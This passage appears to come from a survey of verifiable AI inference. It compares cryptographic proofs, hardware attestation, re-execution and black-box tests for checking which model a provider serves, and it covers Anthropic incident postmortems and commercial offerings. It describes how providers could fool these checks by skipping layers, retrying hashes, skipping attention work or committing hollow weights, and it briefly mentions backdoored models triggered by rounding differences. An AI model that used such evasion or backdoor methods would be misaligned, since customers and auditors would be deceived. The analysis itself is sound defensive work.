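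Customers download 6.5 megabytes once per commitment and an 18.78-megabyte proof for each 1,024-token request. Pogorelec reports that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. Because the extra threads barely help, someone with many proofs would probably check them faster by giving each its own thread.

Claude helped build the system, and its choices can be hard to audit, so the team stated and proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The release includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. Correctness matters most in the verifier because a faulty one could accept a false proof, whereas errors in the prover would normally only make its proofs fail. The prover still has to get the random padding right, or its proofs could leak the weights.

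### What the overhead is measured against

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per batch as vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much as vLLM needed under the heaviest load tested. Song describes the baseline more exactly as prefill time.

The speeds fit this description. If proving runs at 111 tokens per second and takes 72 times as much compute as serving, the server was handling about 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU. Cai and colleagues measured 971 tokens per second on an H100 generating text with a model that uses half as many weights per token.

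Karvonen and colleagues estimate that writing a token costs three to five times as much as reading one, so the overhead of proving a request depends on how long the reply is relative to the prompt. At that ratio, serving a request with a 524-token prompt and a 500-token reply costs as much as reading 2,024 to 3,024 tokens. Proving it costs as much as reading about 74,000 tokens, so the overhead would be 24 to 36 times.

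This assumes that one proof covers the whole reply, but a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the one the model considers most likely to follow the text, according to *Sable*. Covering a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs, which would use more than an hour of GPU time and total 9.4 gigabytes. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but by a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second therefore counts all the tokens the prover reads, most of which can come from the prompt.

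*Sable* checks every token of the reply and where the reply stops. Its overhead is 41 to 50 times what running its own whole-number server takes, or about 90 times what a standard 8-bit server takes on a 4,096-token request that is nearly all prompt. The two systems therefore have similar overheads despite their quite different designs.

An auditor who has the weights can check a reply with TOPLOC or DiFR in one prefill pass. FlashProve's 72-fold overhead is therefore roughly the extra work needed to let someone without the weights check a reply.

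### What it would cost to use

FlashProve takes about 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests, or 9.3 GPU-seconds per 1,024-token request. At the $2.50 per hour that *Sable* assumes as the rental price of its own GPU, each proof costs about two thirds of a cent. In the earlier examples, a dishonest host saved $0.002 on each reply. Proving every reply would cost about three times that, so it makes little sense when the only worry is a host trying to save money. It might make sense for a few important replies, such as the summary of a contract.

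A million proofs would take about 2,600 GPU-hours and nearly 19 terabytes of storage. Proving can wait until after the reply, so a provider could reduce the burden by running the prover at night, when its GPUs are less busy.

A provider can save money by proving only some of its replies. The extra GPU time is the share of replies proved multiplied by the overhead, so if a proof takes 72 times as much GPU time as processing the prompt, proving 1% of requests adds 72% to prompt-processing time. For requests like the one above, it adds about 24% to 36% to the total GPU time, which includes generating the replies. A provider that answers a billion requests a day, with 1,024 tokens in each, would still need roughly 1,100 H100s running around the clock to prove 1% of them, and would produce 188 terabytes of proofs a day.

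But an auditor doesn't need to prove a fixed percentage of replies. Catching cheating on 1% of requests requires proving 299 random replies, at one proof each. This takes about 46 minutes on one GPU and produces 5.6 gigabytes of proofs. Catching cheating on 0.1% of requests requires about 3,000 proofs, which take under eight hours and cost about $19 at the same rental price.

These figures assume that honest replies always pass, which is doubtful if the provider answers with its ordinary floating-point model but the proof covers a whole-number version. As with re-execution, the auditor has to choose which replies to check after the provider has sent them. It also has to count a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise a provider with something to hide could claim that the prover had broken down.

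## What does a cryptographic proof leave unproved?

FlashProve and *Sable* prove that a whole-number version of a model produced a reply, while most providers answer with a floating-point version. An honest provider may therefore be unable to prove a reply that the right model generated. A successful proof ties the reply only to the weights the provider committed to, and the answer can still be wrong.

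### Whole-number proofs, floating-point replies

*Sable*'s whole-number model chose a different token from the original at 13.7% of positions. If each token in a reply had that same independent chance of differing, a 20-token reply would match completely about one time in 19, and a 500-token reply almost never would. The real odds are probably better, because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to its own wording than to a test text. But Song expects the two versions to diverge on long texts and wherever two tokens are almost equally likely, and the provider then can't produce a proof.

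Failed proofs can also leak secrets. Whether the two versions agree depends on numbers hidden inside the model, so a customer who sees which proofs fail learns a little about those numbers. Song calculates that if one reply in a million fails for this reason, about a million requests are enough to break the zero-knowledge guarantee.

A provider can avoid both problems by serving the whole-number version to everyone, as *Sable* does, but it then serves a slightly different model at a lower speed. Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, tries to prove what the ordinary server computed:

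1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights in the format it actually runs. The commitment also covers the number formats, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and an error limit for each kind of operation.
2. The server answers in ordinary floating point while added code records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step.
3. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, and a hash picks random pieces of it to prove.
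4. For each piece, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the error limit.

For a sum of products such as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, the limit has the form

|recorded − exact| ≤ γ(|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + …) + η,

where γ depends on the number format and the length of the sum, and η allows for numbers too small for the format to hold. Suppose two products, 1,000 and −999, add up to 1. A common 16-bit format can be off by one part in 256, so the honest error could be as large as 1,999/256, or about 7.8. A rule that accepted only results within 1% of the exact value would reject an honest server, but Song's limit grows with the size of the terms.

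Each check starts from the server's own recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from one step to the next. Song also tried checking whole layers at a time. On a small Qwen model, the accumulated error limit was typically about 10⁸⁷ times as large as the change the layer made, so the check could never have failed.

Honest servers seem to stay within the limits. Song tested five models of 0.8 to 30 billion weights and found no violation in about 1.85 million checks of matrix and expert-layer computations. In an earlier test with PyTorch's default settings, however, an honestly served small Qwen model exceeded the limits by a factor of up to 31 while reading prompts, in 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two of its matrix multiplications. The provider has to change the setting responsible and one other, which lowers throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%. Recording the data lowered throughput by another 1% to 13%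 in tests with a 4-billion-weight model.

The checks also caught cheaper copies. When Song simulated an 8-bit copy of the small Qwen model, every 8-bit matrix multiplication fell outside its limit, and these made up 68% of the computation. This is a strong result because most black-box tests miss 8-bit copies, but real 8-bit hardware may behave differently from the simulation.

### How much of the computation can be wrong?

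FlashProve-Next samples separately from three pools: reading the input, generating the reply, and choosing tokens. With a single pool, a long prompt could hide a provider's use of a cheaper model for the reply. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation is about 5% of the work, so writing the entire reply with another model would make only about 5% of the pool wrong.

The guarantee applies when the wrong share of any pool reaches a public threshold, 50% by default. By the spot-check formula, a reply at the threshold σ passes k random checks of one pool with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. The provider can also retry, by changing a random value in its commitment, until the hash makes a lucky selection. With Q such tries, its chance of success is at most

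Q(1 − σ)ᵏ.

Song allows for 2⁶⁴ tries. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance is 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in two trillion. A stricter threshold needs more checks:

| Threshold | Checks per pool | Checks in total | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song acknowledges that at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still be accepted. The guarantee stops there, but a provider would be very unlikely to get that far, because a single sampled piece outside its limit makes the proof fail. A reply with 49% of one pool wrong would pass about once in 2¹⁰² tries. A provider that made a trillion tries could expect to have a reply accepted with about 23% of the pool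 wrong, so the practical limit is probably nearer a quarter than a half.

In a second mode, an auditor supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to its record, which prevents private retries. The default threshold then requires 51 checks per pool, and a reply with 23% of one pool wrong passes about once in 600,000 attempts. A reply with 1% wrong still passes 60% of the time, but a provider that did this on every reply would have less than a 1% chance of passing ten audits.

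Song defends the loose default because the usual ways of saving money are coarse. Routing a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation wrong, while mixing two models within one reply means keeping both in memory and saves less than half. This seems right for a host trying to cut costs, but it is less reassuring when someone wants to change one sentence of an answer.

A provider can also sometimes satisfy the checks without doing the work. Because zero times any weight is zero, it could skip a layer and record zeros as the layer's inputs and outputs. In one test, skipping every other layer saved 38% of the computation, but the first version of the checks counted only 0.01% of the work as wrong. Song now also counts a step as wrong if the steps that feed it are wrong. Song gives two figures for the same test under this rule, 38% and 99%, which are on opposite sides of the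 default threshold.

### What Song tested and what is out of scope

Song has proved complete replies only from small models. The first full proof covered 152 tokens from the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3. It used all 315 checks and took 65 minutes on a consumer GPU, about a thousand times as long as the reply took to generate. A later version with 153 checks took nine and a half minutes on a larger GPU, about 103 times as long as the reply. The proof for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 was a development run with only six checks. For the 30-billion-weight model, Song proved separate matrix multiplications, which revealed the weights involved and were not linked to the reply the server sent. The design is promising, but there is no evidence yet that it works for a complete reply from a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick. Song expects large services to prove about 1% of their replies.

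FlashProve-Next does not try to stop a provider from nudging the choice between nearly tied tokens. A provider could also generate the reply several times with different random numbers and send the version it prefers. Neither would save money, but a provider could use either to steer an answer.

A provider can skip more of the computation when the document is long. A model reading a long text gives most of the earlier words very little weight, so ignoring them would change the result by less than ordinary rounding does. Song found that a provider that knew exactly which words to ignore could skip 12% to 15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 52% to 55% at about 33,000. Recording one extra number per attention calculation lowered the figure for the longer texts to between 33% and 37%. A real provider would have to guess which words to ignore and would probably save less. But a forty-page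 contract might run to 25,000 tokens, so the law firm's request is the kind that lets a provider skip the most work.

Song also leaves out cheats designed to get around the checks. One of these could skip about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, with an unknown effect on quality. The first version does not support requests that set the temperature or ask for token probabilities. It also doesn't cover text written by another model, such as the reasoning summaries that many APIs return.

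### What is in the commitment?

These proofs have a more basic limit that better arithmetic doesn't remove. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a provider with secret weights can publish a valid commitment and valid proofs for a large model that is effectively a much smaller one.

The proofs in such a case are mathematically sound, but Gong and colleagues explain that the proofs tie the reply to the committed weights, not to any model that outsiders know. The researchers found that Ledger Academy and CoinGecko, two popular reference sources on cryptocurrency, describe these proofs as if they also certified a model's size. A provider could profit from that belief because customers often treat size as a sign of quality and some prices depend on it.

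Customers can check an open-weight model's commitment against the developer's files. For closed models, researchers have proposed verifiable evaluations, in which the provider runs the committed model on a public set of questions, proves each answer, and publishes the proofs with the score. Anyone can then confirm that the secret weights behind the commitment produced that score. When the law firm later receives a reply with a proof, it checks that the proof uses the same commitment. The firm then knows the model's test score, though it still doesn't know the weights.

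Proving the answers to 1,000 short questions at FlashProve's speed would take about 2.6 GPU-hours, or roughly $6.50 at the rental price used earlier, and produce 19 gigabytes of proofs. This assumes one proof per answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice test. Proving every token of 500-token answers would raise the cost to about $3,200.

A public test is weak because a developer can train a model on its questions. An outside evaluator could instead send secret questions through the API, check a proof with each answer, and publish a signed score next to the commitment. A provider that recognised the evaluator could not switch to a better model, because it couldn't prove that model's answers against the same commitment. The score would then apply to what the public gets, provided customers or auditors also check proofs of ordinary replies.

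Regulators would need a similar link. According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that proofs could let regulators make providers serve only approved models, but this would work only if each approval identified a commitment. A test score does not show how many weights a model has, so a small model that scored well enough would pass. That would matter little to customers who care about answer quality, but a rule based on model size would fail.

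Scores also expire when the commitment changes, so a developer that updates its weights monthly has to repeat the tests each time. The same problem arises because one FlashProve commitment can cover only a limited number of requests. A provider that answered a billion requests a day and proved 1% of them would use up a commitment in less than two days. It could keep the old scores only by proving that the weights were the same.

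### FlashProve's own limits

FlashProve is a research prototype, and its restrictions exclude most commercial traffic. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and the forty-page contract is probably more than twenty times that limit. Song points out that it covers only greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, or decoding with a fixed random seed. It also does not handle the hidden prompts and hidden reasoning that commercial APIs add.

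FlashProve works with 4-bit weights, so a provider that served customers the 8-bit version from the speed comparison might not be able to prove every reply.

A machine-checked proof doesn't establish that the software is correct. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean and a running program, and that the team doesn't promise that the three match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the team supplies an interactive tool to help.

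Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a similar warning about Lean results in general. It says that Lean code carries an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. One reason is that Lean guarantees only the statement it was given. If that statement is weaker than the paper's claim, the proof can be flawless and the claim still false. The advice applies to FlashProve because Claude helped build it.

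A Lean proof establishes that the slow Lean verifier accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The fast C++ verifier, which most customers would use, has no such guarantee. The two verifiers agreed in tests, which is good evidence that the C++ one handles ordinary proofs correctly, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof that the tests didn't cover. For an important reply, the law firm could also run the slow verifier.

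The proof that the weights stay secret is also incomplete. According to Song, the Lean proofs of soundness and zero knowledge cover a single request, and the team has not yet formalized zero knowledge for batches. FlashProve reaches its headline speed with batches of 24, so a developer with secret weights would have to choose between the highest speed and the most thoroughly checked protection. Song's own system has 696 machine-checked Lean declarations, but no proof yet links them to the code that builds its proofs.

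### A genuine answer can still be wrong

Even if all these gaps were closed and the law firm received a perfect proof that the advertised model had written its summary, the summary might still include a made-up termination clause or omit the real one on page 31. The proof would pass because the advertised model did write that summary. A lawyer would have to read the contract to find the mistake.

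With FlashProve-Next, a customer could tell if the provider changed the hidden prompt but could not see what it contained. If a provider's first commitment included an instruction to give worse answers on some subject, as Anthropic had planned to do for some Fable requests, every reply would still come with a valid proof. Tests on that subject might reveal the instruction, if an evaluator thought to run them.

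The weights can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Song cites research in which a tampered model gave different answers depending on harmless rounding differences between serving set-ups. An evaluator could test such a model on one set-up and find nothing wrong while customers on another got bad answers. Committing to the configuration that customers use makes this easier to investigate, but Song treats backdoors as outside the scope of verifiable inference.

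Song's system also doesn't check whether information from outside tools is true. If the model finds a false statement in a web search, the proof can confirm that the model received that text and based its reply on it. The proof also can't show whether a model that stopped reasoning early, under the agreed prompt and settings, should have reasoned for longer.

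## Which changes would each method catch?

A customer who suspects a provider of cutting costs needs a different check from one who wants to know whether an update broke something. The table compares the methods on eight kinds of change. The signed hash column assumes the provider publishes only a signed hash of the weights. Both q and f stand for the share of requests that go to the wrong model.

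| | Black-box test | Signed hash | Re-execution check | Hardware attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | Usually, with a few hundred replies | No | Yes | If the measurement covers the weights | Yes |
| Quantized copy | Rarely at 8 bits, sometimes at 4 | No | Yes, with enough tokens | If it also covers the engine's settings | If the proof covers the number format |
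| Changed hidden prompt | If it alters replies to the test prompts | No | If the checker has the agreed prompt | If the measurement covers the prompt | If the commitment covers the prompt |
| Lower reasoning budget | Sometimes, through worse answers | No | If the checker sees the hidden reasoning | If the measurement covers the budget | If the commitment covers the budget |
| Partial rerouting | At a cost that grows as 1/q² | No | With about 3/f checks | If the customer checks every connection | With about 3/f proofs |
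| Overbilled tokens | No | No | If the checker sees the hidden tokens | If the measured software counts them and signs the count | If the proof covers the count |
| Serving bug | If it noticeably changes replies | No | If the checker's software lacks the bug | No | Often, because the proof fails |
| Openly announced update | Yes, as a change of unknown kind | If the weights change | Yes, as a mismatch with the old version | Yes, as a new measurement | Yes, as a new commitment |
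| Whom must the customer trust? | The source of the reference replies | The provider | The checker | Chip makers, software reviewers and whoever guards the machine | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Must the provider cooperate? | No | Yes | Yes, except for temperature-zero tests of open-weight models | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone check past replies? | Only in bulk, if the customer saved them | No | If the full text and the seed survive | If the customer kept a signed reply and the attestation | If the provider kept its records, or already issued a proof |

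Many of the entries for attestation and proof begin with "if" because both methods compare the server with a configuration that the provider has declared, so they miss changes to anything outside it, such as a hidden prompt. In three incidents in 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on X ran with altered system prompts, which *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) attributes to rogue employees or bad updates. An attestation that covered only the weights and the inference engine would not have detected any of these changes.

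Overbilling is the only change in the table that a customer cannot catch without the provider's help. Song's FlashProve-Next includes the billed usage figures in the statement it proves, so an inflated count would contradict the record of tokens the model generated.

None of the methods distinguishes an announced update from a secret one. Someone has to compare the date of the change with the provider's announcements. This is easier with a dated hash than with a black-box test, which shows only that replies are different.

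*Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a personal survey of the field, points out that an ordinary chat request is not enough for attestation or verifiable serving. The customer's software has to check an attestation before sending a request or a proof after receiving the answer, whereas a black-box test uses the API as it is.

### A host that sends 10% of its traffic to a 4-bit copy

Suppose a host advertises an open-weight model at 16 bits and sends a random 10% of requests to a 4-bit copy.

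If a black-box test needs 100 replies to recognise the copy when the copy answers every request, it needs 10,000 when the copy answers a tenth of them. At 30 tokens per reply and $12 per million tokens, 10,000 replies cost about $3.60. But the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues also needs 100 local replies for each prompt, so the auditor would have to generate a million on their own machine. An honest host's undocumented prompt or temperature can also change the replies more than rerouting a tenth of requests does.

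*API-TAIL* presents a test that catches many cases of 10% rerouting with 200 requests and less than 16 cents in API charges. The auditor scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, then finds the single temperature that best fits the batch. This accounts for most of the effect of an honest host's settings, which shift all the replies together. The auditor then counts the replies that are still unusually surprising. The test caught 10% rerouting at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it wrongly flagged an honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. Model equality testing and the rank-based test caught nothing in the settings where *API-TAIL* compared all three.

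Those 200 requests would not settle this case, because every substitute in the experiments was a different model. The researchers counted hosts that advertise 8-bit weights as honest and analysed 4-bit hosts separately. Even when the substitute was a different model, the results depended on which two models were compared. In one set-up, the test never caught the rerouting of 10% of requests to the model's previous release, and it caught the rerouting of 25% only 7% of the time.

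For re-execution, the spot-check formula gives 29 replies, provided the checker can judge each reply correctly. Karvonen and colleagues come close to that accuracy with 1,000-token replies. With 100-token replies, the checker would have to pool several to reach a verdict. Nine in ten of the pooled replies would be genuine, which would dilute the evidence much as in a black-box test.

Attestation does not rely on sampling if the customer's software checks every connection and the measurement covers the weights and the engine's settings. A machine running the 4-bit copy would have a different measurement, so the software would not send it the prompt. A spot check would find the copy only after it had answered prompts. Attestation fails if the host can forge reports, which a host that owns its machines may be able to do.

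Cryptographic checking would again take 29 proofs. At FlashProve's speed, they would take about four and a half minutes of GPU time, total 545 megabytes and cost about 19 cents. But FlashProve doesn't suit this case because it proves a 4-bit whole-number version of the model, so a reply from the host's 4-bit copy might pass more easily than a genuine 16-bit one. FlashProve-Next checks the format the server really uses and caught a simulated 8-bit copy, so 29 of its proofs would probably be enough, once Song can prove complete replies from a large model.

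A check that misses most bad replies needs a larger sample. Guo and colleagues' method recognised 8-bit copies at rates that would require about 290 to 2,300 proofs for a 95% chance of catching this host. They didn't test 4-bit copies, which should be easier to recognise.

If the host halves the share of requests it diverts, a black-box test takes four times as much work, because the work grows with the inverse square of that share. The number of spot checks or proofs needed only doubles, because it grows with the inverse of the share.

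All these figures assume the host diverts requests at random. A host that uses the copy only at busy hours would pass any audit run at night, so the auditor has to spread the sample over the day.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes an unintended change, in which three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic says that the bugs alone were responsible and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

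The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. A change in load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

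Anthropic doesn't explain how the long-context set-up made answers worse. If it changed the calculation by more than rounding, a re-execution check or a proof against the normal set-up would have failed on each misrouted reply. In that case, by the spot-check formula, 373 random checks would have given a 95% chance of finding the error when 0.8% of replies were misrouted, and 18 would have been enough at the peak. A black-box test that needs 100 replies to recognise the wrong set-up when every reply comes from it would have needed about 1.6 million replies at 0.8% and 3,900 at the peak.

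Those numbers are too low for an auditor who sends every request in one conversation. The routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually did too. An auditor would have had to start many separate conversations.

Attestation would have caught this if the customer's list of approved measurements contained only the normal set-up. Anthropic ran both kinds of server itself, so both could have produced valid reports.

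A misconfiguration of Anthropic's TPU servers on 25 August caused a different fault, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

An outside tester was well placed to find this one. A script that sends English prompts and looks for Thai letters needs no reference copy and no statistics beyond a count. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its own release process. A re-execution check like Karvonen's would also have shown a large gap at each stray token. Proofs would have been less dependable. FlashProve checks one token of the reply by default, so it would usually have missed a stray word in the middle. FlashProve-Next samples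 105 token choices by default, so it would have had about a one-in-five chance of checking a single bad token in a 500-token reply.

The last fault was in the compiler, the program that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. Before choosing a token, the software narrows the options to the most likely candidates. The software computed the probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then rank different tokens first, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out of the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025, it rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing the rewrite had fixed the cause.

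The rewrite exposed another bug that the workaround had hidden. A fast, approximate routine for finding the likeliest tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company switched to an exact routine and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

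Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Thai and Chinese characters to this bug as well, but Anthropic traces them to the separate misconfiguration.

Whether re-execution would have caught the bug depends on the kind of check. A check that repeats the token sampling with independent software would have found the most likely token still on its list and flagged the host's choice. Fingerprints of the model's internal state, such as TOPLOC's, would probably have passed, because the fault occurred after the model had finished its calculation. Cankaya's exact matching could even have confirmed the wrong answer, because it recreates the conditions of the original run, including the batch size, and so might have recreated the bug.

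If Anthropic had committed to an exact sampling rule, a proof that checked token choices exactly would have failed on any affected token it happened to check. But if Anthropic had committed to the approximate routine instead, the routine's mistakes might have counted as correct.

Outside testers would have struggled to detect the compiler bug. Cai and colleagues found that Anthropic's API did not return token probabilities, which ruled out the cheapest kind of monitoring. At temperature zero, dropping the most likely token changes the reply, but testers would have seen this only if the bug affected one of their requests.

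Attestation would not have caught either TPU fault, because the servers were running the software that Anthropic meant to run. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the complaints it was seeing with its recent changes. A public record of dated measurements might have helped, because it would have let outsiders match complaints to the releases of 25 and 26 August.

Anthropic found the bugs through users' complaints. Its own evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on Anthropic's status page, described two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began. The company's main remedy was more behavioural testing, including quality evaluations that run continuously on the live service.

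### Faults that pass a proof, and changes too rare to measure

Customers complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the tool and related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and told users in a message inside the tool.
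- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool went on clearing it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

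Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. A proof for each reply would have passed, because the API had worked correctly throughout. Such a proof connects a request to a reply, and the faults were in Claude Code, which wrote the requests. It had requested less reasoning, discarded the earlier reasoning and sent the extra instruction.

A test of the finished product also covers that program, but it may not be sensitive enough. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. If the share of coding tasks solved falls from 70% to 67%, an evaluator needs about 3,800 tasks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, assuming independent tasks and a 5% false-alarm rate.

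Detecting that a model has changed costs much less than measuring whether it got worse. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detect changes with "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two likeliest next tokens are nearly tied. Even at the lowest temperature, the model sometimes answers with one token and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers becomes rare or disappears. To find these prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that get different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs they tried. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with the next-cheapest black-box method.

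The team tested this on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, without any provider's cooperation. It works on closed models and needs no token probabilities. But as with log-probability tracking, a new GPU or a different compiler setting can also trigger an alarm.

Proofs and re-execution checks are better suited to catching changes too rare to show up in samples of behaviour. Anthropic's routing error also affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service. Finding it there would have taken 1,663 random checks, while the black-box test in the earlier comparison would have needed about 31 million replies. On Google Cloud, the error affected less than 0.0004% of requests (one in 250,000), so even perfect spot checks would have needed a sample of about 750,000.

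At such rates, a customer can tell whether a particular reply came from the wrong server only by checking that reply. If the law firm's contract had been one of the few sent there, an affordable audit of the service would probably have missed it. Checking a proof of that one summary against the normal configuration could have revealed the error.

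## Why have most providers not offered verifiable serving?

As of December 2026, no large developer sells customers a proof of which model wrote a particular reply. A few small companies sell attested serving of open-weight models. Larger companies are building services on the same kind of hardware, but they mostly promise to keep customers' data private. Few of them offer to show which model is running, although the same attestation could do so.

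### What providers offer

Tinfoil, Phala and NEAR AI run open-weight models inside TEEs and let customers check the attestations. All three promise privacy, and Miller describes Phala's hardware as a way for the company to show that it keeps its promise not to store prompts. They differ on model identity. Tinfoil's measurement covers the weights. NEAR AI's attestation includes the model's name, which let a client catch the swapped DeepSeek model in May. Phala advertises a signed receipt with every reply, but the receipt's value depends on what the attested software checks before signing it.

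These companies are small. Phala handled 40 to 75 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, at most 0.3% of the platform's total, until OpenRouter dropped it in November.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, added confidential computing on 16 September to Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment of its models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the new tier pairs a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the prompts. Cohere is selling the tier for privacy. It says every reply comes with an attestation report covering the hardware, software and security policies, but it doesn't mention the model. It plans to publish the whole serving stack so that auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log or leak data. If that software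 hashes the weights as it loads them, the reports could identify the model too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a service in which prompts and replies stay encrypted inside attested hardware that OpenAI's own engineers cannot look into. The company lists it as an alpha, with no date for general release. It has not published a price, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). OpenAI, too, is promising privacy, and has not advertised the service as a way to check which model answered.

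Google already runs attested servers for its own AI features, to keep users' requests private. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system for confidential serving, argues that Google's assurances are hard to verify because the code is closed and there is no binary to inspect. It also notes that Anthropic has published only a high-level overview of its approach, with nothing that others could deploy. That overview, written with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, describes a form of attested key release, which controls which machines can read confidential data but doesn't tell an API customer which model replied. Anthropic called the overview "just a sketch of our research", as the IT company noze points out in *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

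Cryptographic proofs, by contrast, establish the model's identity but let the provider read the prompt. Anthropic released FlashProve as research and, in a passage that Constantin quotes, calls it "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". No lab appears to have announced plans to deploy it, but that doesn't show that no lab has such plans. Anthropic lists detecting tampered inference servers among its uses, and a lab could do that internally without telling customers.

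At least one start-up, Attestable, wants to sell such proofs. It announced $20 million in funding on 11 August and published results for Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion weights. It reported proving 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a single 16,000-token text. Its proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes, and each takes under a second to verify. These figures would be better than FlashProve's in several respects. But Attestable labels them alpha results, and noze found on 12 August that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its tests. The law firm's forty-page contract would probably not fit within the 16,000-token limit.

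| Offer | Status in December 2026 | Promises privacy? | Promises model identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | On sale | Yes | Yes, the measurement covers the weights |
| NEAR AI | On sale | Yes | Partly, a client can check the attested model name |
| Phala | On sale | Yes | Partly, through signed receipts |
| Cohere Model Vault | On sale | Yes | Not advertised |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Alpha test | Yes | Not advertised |
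| Google Private AI Compute | In use for Google's own features | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's attested design | Published sketch | Yes | No |
| FlashProve | Research prototype | No | Yes |
| Attestable | Alpha results | No | Yes |

A provider doesn't have to identify the model to satisfy a customer who wants privacy. The customer needs to know that the software can't copy the prompt out of the protected machine. Inspecting the code can show this regardless of which weights it loads, so the provider can leave the weights out of the measurement. Including them would take one more hash in the measured configuration and a check at loading time, which Tinfoil has already built. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for why a company that already pays for protected machines leaves the model out.

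### Customers mostly ask for privacy

The better explanation for these services is that customers ask for confidentiality. In the weeks before Cohere's launch, two disputes raised worries about what providers see and keep. According to press reports that Kerner cites, Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's from proprietary cybersecurity work. In the other dispute, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of a famous problem.

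Faisal names hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies as organisations that often could not send their records to an outside AI provider. Private inference lets a provider sell to them. A proof of model identity would win much less new business, because a hospital that is not allowed to disclose patient records to a provider still can't do so when it knows which model the provider is running.

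Judging by what providers advertise, customers seldom seem to ask for proof of a model's identity, though no provider has published figures on this. OpenRouter's traffic seems to support the inference, since customers there could have chosen attested hosts and nearly all chose others. But customers behind a gateway often can't check the attestation, so they had little reason to prefer those hosts. The traffic figures also leave out companies that buy directly from a TEE host.

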